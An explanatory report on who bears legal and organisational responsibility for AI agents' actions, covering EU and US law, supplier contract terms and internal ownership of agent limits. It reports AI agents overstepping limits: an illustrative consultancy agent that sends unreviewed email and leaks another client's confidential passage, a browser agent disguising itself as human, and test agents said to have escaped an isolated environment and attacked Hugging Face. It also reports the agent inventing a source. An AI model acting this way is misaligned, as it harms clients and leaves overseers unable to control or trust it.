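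Vague instructions make actual authority harder to determine. If the practice lead tells a human assistant to "keep the client informed", agency law uses the doctrine of implied authority to work out what else the instruction permits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this with value alignment, the computer science problem of getting a system to do what people want when their instructions are incomplete. It also argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, an AI agent cannot owe any duties, so someone else has to bear them.

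#### Contracts that software makes

US law covered software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can initiate an action or respond without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract is not invalid solely because such a program helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is broad enough for modern AI agents, but notes that this condition leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, also allows electronic agents to bind a party even if no human reviewed the deal.

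If the consultancy's agent clicks "I agree" on a one-year database subscription while researching a report, the consultancy will probably owe the fee. Withdrawing the agent's access to payment details would protect the consultancy more reliably than arguing later that the agent's click did not bind it.

#### A vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday (the company, not its software) could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. The court did not decide whether discrimination had occurred. If the theory succeeds, a supplier that takes over part of a client's decision-making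 can be directly liable under employment law. The employers would still be subject to the same law.

#### Permission to enter other people's systems

An organisation may also be unable to give its agent all the access its staff have. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court found that the marketplace was likely to succeed under federal and Californian computer-access laws, and at that stage rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission. The court granted an injunction, but a later order suspended it pending an appeal, so the question remains open. A law firm or university whose agent logs in to a subscription database with a researcher's password faces the same uncertainty, and the database's terms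 may prohibit such logins anyway.

### The EU AI Act: providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The consultancy is a deployer, and the company that sells it a finished agent is the provider. If the consultancy built its own agent on an outside company's model and put it into service under its own name, it would hold both roles.

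The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
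- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and identify any that the deployer should put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For an agent that sends emails, for example, a stop button is of little use once a message has gone out. Requiring approval before each message would be closer to the aim of Article 14, although the Article does not prescribe this.

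Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst who can read the agent's drafts but cannot stop them from going out would therefore not be enough. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

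Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so it does not say whether the overseer should be a manager, a technician or someone else. But the overseer must have real authority. This requirement closely matches the condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, which is that a person knows the system and understands that they may have to answer for it.

#### Which knowledge work counts as high-risk?

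A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Knowledge organisations mostly need to check Annex III, which covers uses in fields such as education, employment and the justice system. Most everyday research and drafting falls outside it.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
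| Scores university applicants or marks exams | Yes | Annex III covers access to education and the evaluation of learning |
| Ranks job applicants or evaluates staff | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment and the management of workers, in any sector |
| Researches and interprets the law for a judge | Yes | Annex III covers assistance to judicial authorities, and similar use in alternative dispute resolution |
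| Researches the law for a lawyer advising a client | Generally no | The lawyer is not a judicial authority and is not working for one |
| Drafts a news article | Generally no | Journalism is not on the list |
| Drafts and emails a policy report | Generally no | Consultancy is not on the list |

The Act also exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only sorts university applications into folders by subject might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants cannot, because profiling people always makes a listed system high-risk.

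These categories depend on an agent's effect on individuals, not on how much it can do by itself. An agent that only suggests exam marks can be high-risk, while one that sends reports to clients unsupervised is not. Articles 14 and 26 impose no duty for most of the work that consultancies, law firms and newsrooms give to agents, though they are a useful model of good practice.

Separate transparency rules in Article 50 can still apply. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom therefore has a legal reason to have an editor review an agent's text before publishing it.

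#### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A university using an agent to assess applicants in October 2026 is not yet subject to Article 26, though data protection and discrimination law already apply.

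Once the duties take effect, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Act does not itself give an injured person a claim for compensation, although a court might treat a breach as evidence of carelessness.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

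Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case is the easiest to reach by accident, because a general-purpose agent can take on a new task from a single instruction. Suppose the consultancy bought its agent to draft reports, and a manager tells it to rank 80 applicants for an analyst's job. Nobody has changed the software, but the agent is now doing high-risk work that its supplier may never have intended. If the consultancy does this regularly, it may have to meet a provider's duties, including a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment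 of conformity with the Act. It is less clear whether a single instruction from one manager would trigger these duties.

The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. So an organisation needs to limit the tasks its agents may perform as well as the files they may open.

### Defective products in the EU

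The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

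Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. A company cannot claim for lost business. The recitals add that purely economic loss and infringements of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

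Claims are mainly against the manufacturer, which can include the maker of a defective component such as a model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available or puts it into service can also be liable as a manufacturer. An organisation that only uses an agent it bought is not liable as a manufacturer.

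If a university's agent deletes a student's personal photographs, the student might therefore have a claim against the agent's supplier. The consultancy's clients would have no such claim over the false source. Under the recitals, information is also not a product, which protects organisations that sell knowledge. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old directive that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product.

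The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Each member state's own law still governs negligence claims.

### United States law in force

Dickinson Wright notes that no federal statute deals specifically with liability for AI agents. California has a narrow one, Assembly Bill 316, which the law firm Baker Botts says took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars such a defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

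This rules out the most direct legal defence based on Matthias's argument. But the section preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, and Lee and colleagues stress that it does not create strict liability. The consultancy could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen this kind of error, or that its supplier shares the fault. The foreseeability argument would be weak for an invented source, since agents' tendency to invent sources is well known.

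A client might also try to sue the supplier. Courts have begun to let claims about AI go forward under product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case over a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed several claims to proceed without deciding whether they were right. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. In the consultancy's case, the client would find it hard to show that the supplier should have required approval if its platform already offered a checkpoint that the consultancy had left switched off.

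Dickinson Wright observes that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also use consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive practices, including poor data security and exaggerated claims about an AI system's accuracy. A consultancy that advertises "fully verified" reports while nobody checks its agent's citations would risk enforcement action.

Computer-crime law fits agents less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation, but a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. The issue became pressing in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation that attributed the attack to about 700 agents. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit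 has since sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and that Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive. These cases concern a developer, but they may show how courts treat harmful access that no human intended.

### Bills that are not law

Congress has several proposals before it, and they would treat deployers quite differently.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced on 29 September, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties, and strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Unlike the EU directive, the bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm. But only individuals, alone or as a class, and the US and state attorneys general could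 sue, so the consultancy's clients could not bring a claim as companies.

The bill would give deployers considerable protection. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Connecting an agent to a mail system as its developer intended would not count as either. A court would have to dismiss a deployer that had done neither from the case if the developer was present and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be held liable in its place. The bill would also restrict the terms by which developers limit their liability to deployers.

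Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill aimed at hacking, on 1 October 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders.

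Because the bill refers to operators, it could cover knowledge organisations, such as a newsroom that sent an agent into a company's servers to look for documents, knowing what the agent might do. In an article that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes, Hawley wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". An organisation that limited its agents' access to outside systems and monitored whether the limits held could argue that it had not been reckless.

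Senator Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act mainly concerns consumers' right to use agents on online platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is before a Senate committee and does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state proposals to make companies liable for chatbots that mislead people and to apply product liability to AI. Some proposals would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow risk management practices.

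### The email under EU and US law

In the first case, the consultancy and both its clients are in the EU. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the email even after December 2027, because drafting a policy report is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Product Liability Directive would not help the clients either, since they are companies with economic losses. They would have to rely on their contracts and national law.

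The second client, whose confidential passage leaked, has the simpler case. If its contract promised confidentiality, it can point to the promise and the disclosure, although national laws differ on whether it must also show fault and on how it proves its loss. If the passage contained information about identifiable people, the General Data Protection Regulation also applies, regardless of the AI Act's risk categories. The consultancy had to keep personal data appropriately secure, which is hard to reconcile with giving an agent access to every client's files. The people concerned can seek compensation for financial or non-financial damage.

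In the United States, the second client would again start with the contract, and ordinarily would not have to prove carelessness to show that the consultancy broke a promise of confidentiality. The first client, which received the false source, could claim that the consultancy failed to do the work with reasonable care, or sue for negligent misrepresentation. It would have to show that it relied on the source and lost something. If it spotted the error the same afternoon, it may have little to claim beyond a reduced fee. If it had already quoted the source to a minister, its loss might be larger but harder to measure. US courts generally limit claims by third parties who rely on carelessly supplied information, so most people who later read the report could not sue.

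Neither client would need to show that the analyst was to blame. The firm's contract with its supplier may determine who ultimately pays, but the clients would still have their claims against the firm.

The law is much less settled on what counts as reasonable care in running an agent. *Moffatt* offers little guidance because the airline presented no evidence about its precautions. A court could ask what comparable firms do, but in 2026 many of them are still working that out. It could also compare the agent with a junior employee, whose drafts a senior colleague would normally read before they reached a client. That comparison counts against the consultancy, although a court might require less care for low-stakes messages, such as confirming a meeting time.

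Lee and colleagues expect defendants to rely on records of how they limited an agent's authority, tested and monitored the agent, and required approvals. The IT team could produce the agent's permissions, but these would show that it could access every client's files and send email unprompted. There would be no record of a decision to give it either power, because nobody had made one.

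## How are limits and responsibility divided between suppliers and the organisation?

An organisation that deploys an AI agent usually relies on several suppliers, who settle much of what the agent can do before the organisation makes any decisions. But only the organisation knows what it has promised its clients, so it has to set the limits that depend on those promises. Suppliers' standard terms also tend to make the organisation responsible for what the agent does, although it knows less about the model than the company that trained it does.

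### The supply chain

IMDA divides the supply chain for agents into six roles. A model developer trains the language model, a platform provider runs the software on which others build agents, and a system provider assembles the finished agent. Tool providers supply the services the agent uses, such as a file store or a mail system. The deployer puts the agent into use, and users give it tasks. One company can fill several roles, but the table assumes that a different company fills each supplier role for the consultancy's agent. Its entries describe how such products generally work, though individual products differ.

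| Party | Limits that it alone can set | What it can only request | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What it trains the model to do or refuse, and who may use the model | That a person reviews the model's advice | The deployer's promises to clients, and whether anyone reads the output |
| Platform provider | Which controls the platform offers, and their default settings | That customers switch the controls on | Why a particular agent needs a particular file |
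| System provider | The finished agent's built-in instructions and workflow | Changes to the model, and that deployers keep to the agent's intended purpose | How the developer trained the model, and the deployer's internal rules |
| Tool provider | What its own service accepts from anyone who holds a given key | That somebody supervises the agent | The task behind a request |
| Deployer | Which work the agent does, which accounts and files it gets, and who approves its actions | Better logs, notice of changes, different default settings | How the developer trained the model, and what suppliers do with the data they receive |
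| User | The wording of a task, and whether to give it to the agent at all | Narrower permissions, or a second reader | Other clients' files, and often the agent's full permissions |

A model developer can build in only the limits that suit nearly all its customers. A rule that a person must read every email before it goes out would suit the consultancy, but it would make a service that sends automatic delivery notices unworkable. The developer therefore leaves that decision to someone further down the supply chain.

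An organisation that keeps a platform's default settings lets the provider decide many of its agent's limits. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal-assistant agents, launched with limited security controls, and IMDA advises organisations to tighten its permissive settings before using it.

The deployer has more power over an agent's daily work than anyone else, but it can't see everything the agent and its supplier do. IMDA warns that organisations may struggle to find out what information an outside agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, and how the supplier stores and uses their data. The consultancy's security lead can ask a supplier about these things, but she usually can't inspect its systems to check the answers.

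### A limit that falls between two suppliers

The consultancy needed a limit that barred the agent from opening one client's files while working for another. Neither the supplier of the file store nor the supplier of the agent platform could have set this limit alone.

The file store can restrict an access key, the code software uses to prove what it may open, to a single folder. But the IT team gave the agent one key to the whole store because the agent would eventually work for every client. The file store accepts any request with this key, and its supplier cannot tell which client's report the agent is drafting. The agent platform has a record of the client, because the analyst named the client when she set the task, but not of which folders belong to which client.

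Both products worked as their suppliers had described. The limit depended on information from both systems, which only the consultancy could combine. For example, the IT team could have created a separate key for each client's folder and set the platform to use only the key for the client named in the task.

A supplier's responsibility for data can also end when the data passes to another supplier. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim responsibility for a customer's data once it has reached another company's application. OpenAI's separate terms for developers of such applications also disclaim responsibility for the content of the requests it passes to them. If an agent on OpenAI's platform sent the confidential passage to an outside citation checker, OpenAI would have disclaimed responsibility to both the consultancy and the checker. The consultancy would have to look for protection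 in the checker's own terms. OpenAI tells customers to read an application's terms before they enable it.

### What model developers fix in advance

Model developers set limits partly through training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions should prevail when they conflict. Trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it is deployed. For example, Claude can withdraw from a conversation with a persistently abusive user, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to rely on its customers to enforce its rule against such abuse.

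Training is less useful for keeping clients' files apart. A developer can train a model to be careful with confidential material, but the model would still have to recognise that a passage belongs to another client, and the passage may contain nothing that shows this.

Developers also impose conditions on their customers through usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 12 November 2026, has special requirements for recommendations in 11 areas, including law, medicine, finance, employment and education. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, any licence the law requires for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy and appropriateness.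 The customer must also tell the individual that AI helped to produce the recommendation.

An analyst who could only forward a recommendation, or raise a concern about it, would not satisfy this policy.

#### Which knowledge work the policy covers

The requirements apply when a law firm's agent prepares a will for a client to sign. They do not apply when the agent writes a research memo that a lawyer uses to write her own advice, because the policy excludes internal drafting, research and analysis that are not delivered as the final recommendation. A university must have a qualified person review an agent's ranking of applicants or its findings of academic misconduct, but not its marking of a multiple-choice exam. The requirements would not have stopped the email, because the consultancy's report was advice to an organisation, not a decision about an individual.

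Anthropic's list overlaps with the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but it also includes legal advice to individuals, and Anthropic's requirements already apply. A law firm in Paris may therefore have to carry out a kind of human review that its supplier requires but the Act does not.

In an earlier update, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current requirements depend on whether the recommendation advises an individual or helps to decide something about one, so they cover an employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants, even if the applicants never see the ranking.

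The policy also makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Consumer-facing chatbots and agents that communicate directly with outside users must disclose that they are AI. It is unclear whether this applies to an agent that emails a business client, but the consultancy could comply either way by adding one line to the email saying that an AI sent it.

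When Anthropic's model controls hardware that could injure people, the company's policy requires the equipment or an independent controller to enforce safety limits, such as a maximum speed or force, regardless of the model's output. The policy has no similar rule for email or files, so a customer may rely solely on a plain-language instruction to the model.

#### How the developer enforces it

Anthropic monitors how customers use its products, and can warn them or limit or end their access. But it cannot see whether a lawyer reads a draft will. The policy also does not define a meaningful review, so a lawyer who approves 50 documents in ten minutes might claim to have complied.

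Marks & Clerk questions how Anthropic will enforce the policy and warns that a company with a public chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to its users' behaviour. For example, a publisher could lose access to a model its editors depend on because of what some readers typed into the chatbot on its website.

### How contracts move the risk

Other contract terms determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, place most of this risk on the customer. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares. The customer must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including setting "appropriate limits" and reviewing the agent's communications. Under these terms, the consultancy would find it hard to blame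 its supplier for letting the agent send an email that nobody had read first.

A firm that has negotiated its own agreement with OpenAI should still read the service terms, because they prevail if the two documents conflict.

OpenAI does take on some risk by promising to cover its API and enterprise customers' losses from claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. This promise, called an indemnity, has several exceptions, including cases where the customer did not use the relevant citation or safety features, combined the output with another company's products, or had no right to use the input.

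The indemnity would be of little use to the consultancy. It would not cover the first client's complaint, because an invented source infringes nobody's intellectual property. The second client might claim that the leaked passage infringed its copyright, but the indemnity might not cover that either, because the consultancy probably had no right to use that client's file for someone else's report and the agent sent its output through another company's mail system.

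#### Meta's terms

Meta proposed to place even more of the risk on its business customers. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, a new version due to take effect on 30 October 2026 would have made businesses "solely responsible" for the risks of AI features and for the resulting content. Businesses could not negotiate the terms, and continued use of Meta's products would have counted as acceptance. They would also have been responsible for content that agencies and contractors handled for them, so a newspaper could have had to answer for an account that its marketing agency ran without its lawyers' knowledge.

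Meta postponed these terms indefinitely on 5 November (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Publishers had objected mainly to a different clause, which would have let Meta collect content from its business customers' websites, so the clause on AI errors could well return in a later version. In *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, Manic (2026) advises businesses not to expect objections to work a second time.

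National Law Review explains that, under Meta's separate Business AI Terms, a business must cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over its use of Business Agents, which are chatbots that answer the business's customers. The terms also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and several other kinds of loss. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot misstated its refund policy. Under terms like Meta's, it might also have had to pay its supplier's legal costs if Moffatt had sued the supplier too.

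#### OpenAI's Business Hub

A contract can also restrict a deployer's claims against its supplier. OpenAI's ChatGPT Business Hub shows businesses how their websites appear in ChatGPT, and its terms also cover Business Agents. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, the original terms, published on 10 November 2026, appeared to make businesses give up certain claims against OpenAI, possibly including claims over content they had published before signing up.

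OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November, hours after Digiday first contacted the company. The new wording limits the release (the promise not to pursue claims) to claims arising from a business's own agent, including the use of customer data with that agent. This helps publishers that want to sue OpenAI over copyright, but the release still covers disputes such as one over a deployer's agent misleading a reader. One lawyer told Digiday that a business could still sue for money but would waive the right to a court order stopping OpenAI from using certain customer data, so it is uncertain how much a business gives up under the release.

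### Why an indemnity does not bind the injured client

The consultancy's clients never agreed to the supplier's terms, so an indemnity in those terms cannot remove the clients' claims against the consultancy or force the clients to sue the supplier instead.

Suppose the second client wins €80,000 from the consultancy. If the supplier has agreed to indemnify the consultancy for this kind of claim, the consultancy pays the client and then recovers the money from the supplier. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at €10,000, the consultancy bears the other €70,000. If the supplier is insolvent, the consultancy may bear all of it. The client is entitled to €80,000 in each case, but may not receive the full amount if the consultancy cannot pay.

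An indemnity in the supplier's favour can make the consultancy pay even when the client sues the supplier instead. If the law allowed the client to sue the supplier and the client won, the supplier could demand the €80,000 and its own legal fees from the consultancy. The consultancy might then be paying for a fault in a product it could not inspect. National Law Review notes that whether an indemnity is enforceable depends on its wording, the claim and the applicable law, but advises businesses to plan as though it will be enforced.

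Even a generous supplier can only cover the cost, because it cannot explain to the client why the consultancy's own IT team granted a permission.

### When work moves and accountability stays

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, propose a theory of when accountability can move to a supplier along with the work. They distinguish two boundaries between organisations, neither of which refers to an agent's limits. The interface boundary is where people start tasks and software passes the work on. The accountability boundary is where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are located.

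Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is costly to buy everything on the market. An AI agent that can find, connect and monitor outside services reduces these costs, so firms can be expected to buy in more of what they now do themselves. Hydari and Muzaffar accept this for the work itself, but they argue that someone must be able to defend the result, and that cheaper connections between companies do not transfer this duty.

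Two factors determine whether it can move. *Verification cost* is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete, defensible and usable. An analyst can compare a page of converted text with the original scan in a minute. If a report has 60 references and each takes five minutes to check, she needs five hours, and she still won't know whether the conclusions follow from the sources. *Responsibility transferability* is the degree to which responsibility for an output can pass to another organisation by contract, under professional rules or in practice. The theory predicts three strategies:

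| Strategy | When the theory predicts it | Example from the consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Component: buy the task in as a separate service | Checking is cheap and responsibility can move | An outside service converts scanned documents into text |
| Integrated: keep the evidence, review and sign-off inside | Checking is costly, or responsibility is hard to move | Senior staff decide whether a report's conclusions are sound |
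| Dual-track: buy in the separable parts and keep the core | The work combines tasks of both kinds | An outside agent finds and formats sources, and the firm checks and signs the report |

The same company can use all three approaches. Hydari and Muzaffar suggest that it might offer document extraction as a component, keep audit sign-off integrated, and take a dual-track approach to legal drafting and the commitments that lawyers eventually file.

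Making work faster to check does not by itself transfer accountability to the supplier. A supplier might link every citation to a library record, reducing the five hours of checking to a few minutes. The client would still hold the consultancy responsible for the report, so the consultancy would still need its own review and sign-off.

The theory also implies that a knowledge organisation should be careful about what it hands over. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "accountability assets" for whatever makes an output legitimate, auditable, reviewable and attributable to a responsible party. They argue that an adequate output that somebody can defend is worth more than an excellent one that nobody can. General-purpose models can approximate much of a consultancy's drafting, but they cannot as easily replace the partner who signs the report or the records of who checked each finding.

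Nobody has yet shown that organisations behave as the theory predicts. Hydari and Muzaffar derive seven propositions and illustrate them with cases from document processing, legal services, audit, clinical decision support and procurement, but these cases do not test the theory. The consultancy in the invented case departed from the prediction by letting an agent complete and send a report that was costly to check and for which the firm remained responsible. Under the theory, this could be classed as a misconfigured boundary, which produces "rule debt", a build-up of decision rules that nobody manages. But if every exception counts as a mistake, no evidence could refute the theory. A fair test would measure verification cost and transferability first, then record which strategies organisations chose and how well those strategies worked.

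### What a deployer can demand, and what it can do alone

If the deployer remains responsible, it needs enough information and control to carry out that role. IMDA recommends that contracts with suppliers settle each side's obligations, particularly on security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, the organisation should reconsider whether the risk of using the agent is acceptable. IMDA also recommends more specific protections, each of which would have helped the consultancy in a different way.

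- **Disclosure.** The supplier describes what the agent can do and how it handles data. This could have told the practice lead that the agent was able to send email without approval. She would also need notice of later changes, because an update could make the description wrong.
- **Logs.** The supplier records which tools the agent used and what it opened. A log would not have stopped the leak, but it could have shown when the agent opened the second client's file. If the agent has its own identity token, the log can distinguish its actions from those of the analyst who set the task.
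- **Scoped keys.** The supplier offers keys that open only certain data or functions. Such keys would have let the IT team keep each client's files apart.

None of these would have stopped the agent from inventing a source. A log might show that the agent never opened the publication it cited, but somebody would have to check it.

A 200-person consultancy may be unable to negotiate with a large supplier, but it can still decide what to connect to the agent. If a supplier does not offer adequate controls, IMDA suggests finding an alternative, building the system in-house or narrowing the agent's use, for example by denying it access to sensitive data. The consultancy could limit the agent to published documents until the supplier offers scoped keys, although the agent would save it less time on client work.

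MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, confines the agents built into vendors' software to each vendor's own platform by default, according to a case study published by IMDA. This keeps the agents from acting freely across MSD's data and systems. Vendors test their agents within their own products, but they may not have tested every action that crosses into another company's product. The standards for connecting such products are also still immature.

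Under MSD's rule, an agent built into the consultancy's drafting software could not have used another company's mail system unless someone had approved the connection. The consultancy would therefore have had to make a decision about client emails, which nobody there did. A drawback of the rule is that staff may have to move work between systems themselves.

The case study gives no figures on whether containment has reduced errors or leaks. The effect of containment also depends on how much of the organisation's software comes from one vendor. If the consultancy kept its files and email in a single vendor's office suite, that vendor's agent could copy the passage and send the report without leaving the vendor's platform.

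## Who inside the organisation should own an agent's limits?

Every agent should have one named owner who answers for its purpose and limits and has the power to stop it. This should usually be the manager whose work the agent does, because she knows what the organisation has promised its clients. She will need help from technical and security staff, who control most of the settings. This recommendation rests on argument and a few published cases, not on a comparison of how often agents go wrong under different ownership arrangements.

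### Singapore's four groups

IMDA offers an illustration of how an organisation might divide the work among four groups:

- Key decision makers, such as board members, executives and department heads, set the goals for using agents, decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach, and choose how to manage risks and escalate problems.
- Product teams design the agent, test it, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it responsibly.
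- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections for product teams to build in, and regularly attack the agent themselves to find weaknesses.
- Users attend training, follow the policies and report problems promptly.

Under this division of responsibility, the decision makers should choose which clients' files an agent may open. At the consultancy, the IT team made that choice by default.

IMDA assigns duties to groups, so an organisation still has to choose a person within each group. Some people belong to more than one group. The practice lead, for example, is a decision maker because she heads a department, and a user when she relies on the agent's drafts.

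### PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents

IMDA's framework includes a case similar to the consultancy's. The AI Factory, an internal team at the professional services firm PwC Singapore, built an application to draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. The user specifies the sections. Three agents, working mostly in sequence, then retrieve and combine source material and produce a draft from templates that PwC keeps up to date.

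PwC divides responsibility for the application among four roles. The first two columns below follow IMDA's account, and the other two are inferences about what someone in each role could know.

| Role | Answers for | Well placed to know | Can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Whether the use meets a real business need, whether people use it responsibly, and whether human oversight is in place | Why the firm wants the reports and what an error would cost | What the agents can open today |
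| Technology Risk Management team | Helping to assess technology, security and compliance risks, and advising on controls | Regulatory requirements and common weaknesses | How staff treat the drafts when a deadline is close |
| AI Factory | Design, choice of model, tools, guardrails, monitoring and updates | What the agents can do and what changed in the last update | Whether an expert would accept the analysis |
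| End users and subject specialists | Checking, refining and approving drafts before anyone relies on them | Whether the content is accurate and follows the firm's methods | Whether the model or its settings have changed |

The AI Factory monitors the model for changes and manages updates itself, instead of leaving this to users. This is sensible, because a reviewer who found the drafts reliable in March cannot tell from a draft that the model changed in April. Reviewers are responsible for the content but not for the agents' access rights, which they are not in a position to judge.

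The Technology Risk team advises on controls, so someone else must decide what happens when the use case owner rejects its advice, and the arrangement leaves open who that is. The use case owner is accountable for responsible use, but in its account IMDA does not say whether she can switch the agents off. IMDA also gives no error rates, so the case shows that a large firm can divide the work this way, but not that doing so improves its reports.

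### A test of a fair allocation

The person who answers for a limit should have:

1. the knowledge to judge whether the limit is right;
2. the authority to change it;
3. the means to watch whether it holds;
4. the power to stop the agent.

A manager who owns an agent's limits needs to understand them, and she needs the authority to change them, a way to monitor the agent and the ability to stop it. Without the knowledge, she will sign a list of permissions she cannot interpret. If she understands the list but lacks authority, she can only ask someone else to change it. If she cannot monitor the agent, she will learn that a limit has failed when a client complains. And if she cannot stop the agent, she may have to wait a day for IT to change a setting while it goes on sending emails.

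The test follows from Porter and colleagues' view that a role responsibility should be achievable. It also adds a requirement for practical powers to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which concerns what a person knows and accepts. Lacking such powers is a common complaint. IBM (2026) reports that two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers it surveyed were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Full control is a demanding standard, however, since few executives fully control anything they are accountable for, including their staff.

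The owner can rely on colleagues for some of the four, which answers the objection that nobody in a large organisation personally has them all. Colleagues can supply knowledge, provided they have a duty to give it to her in a form she can use. She can stop the agent through an IT colleague who must act at once when she calls.

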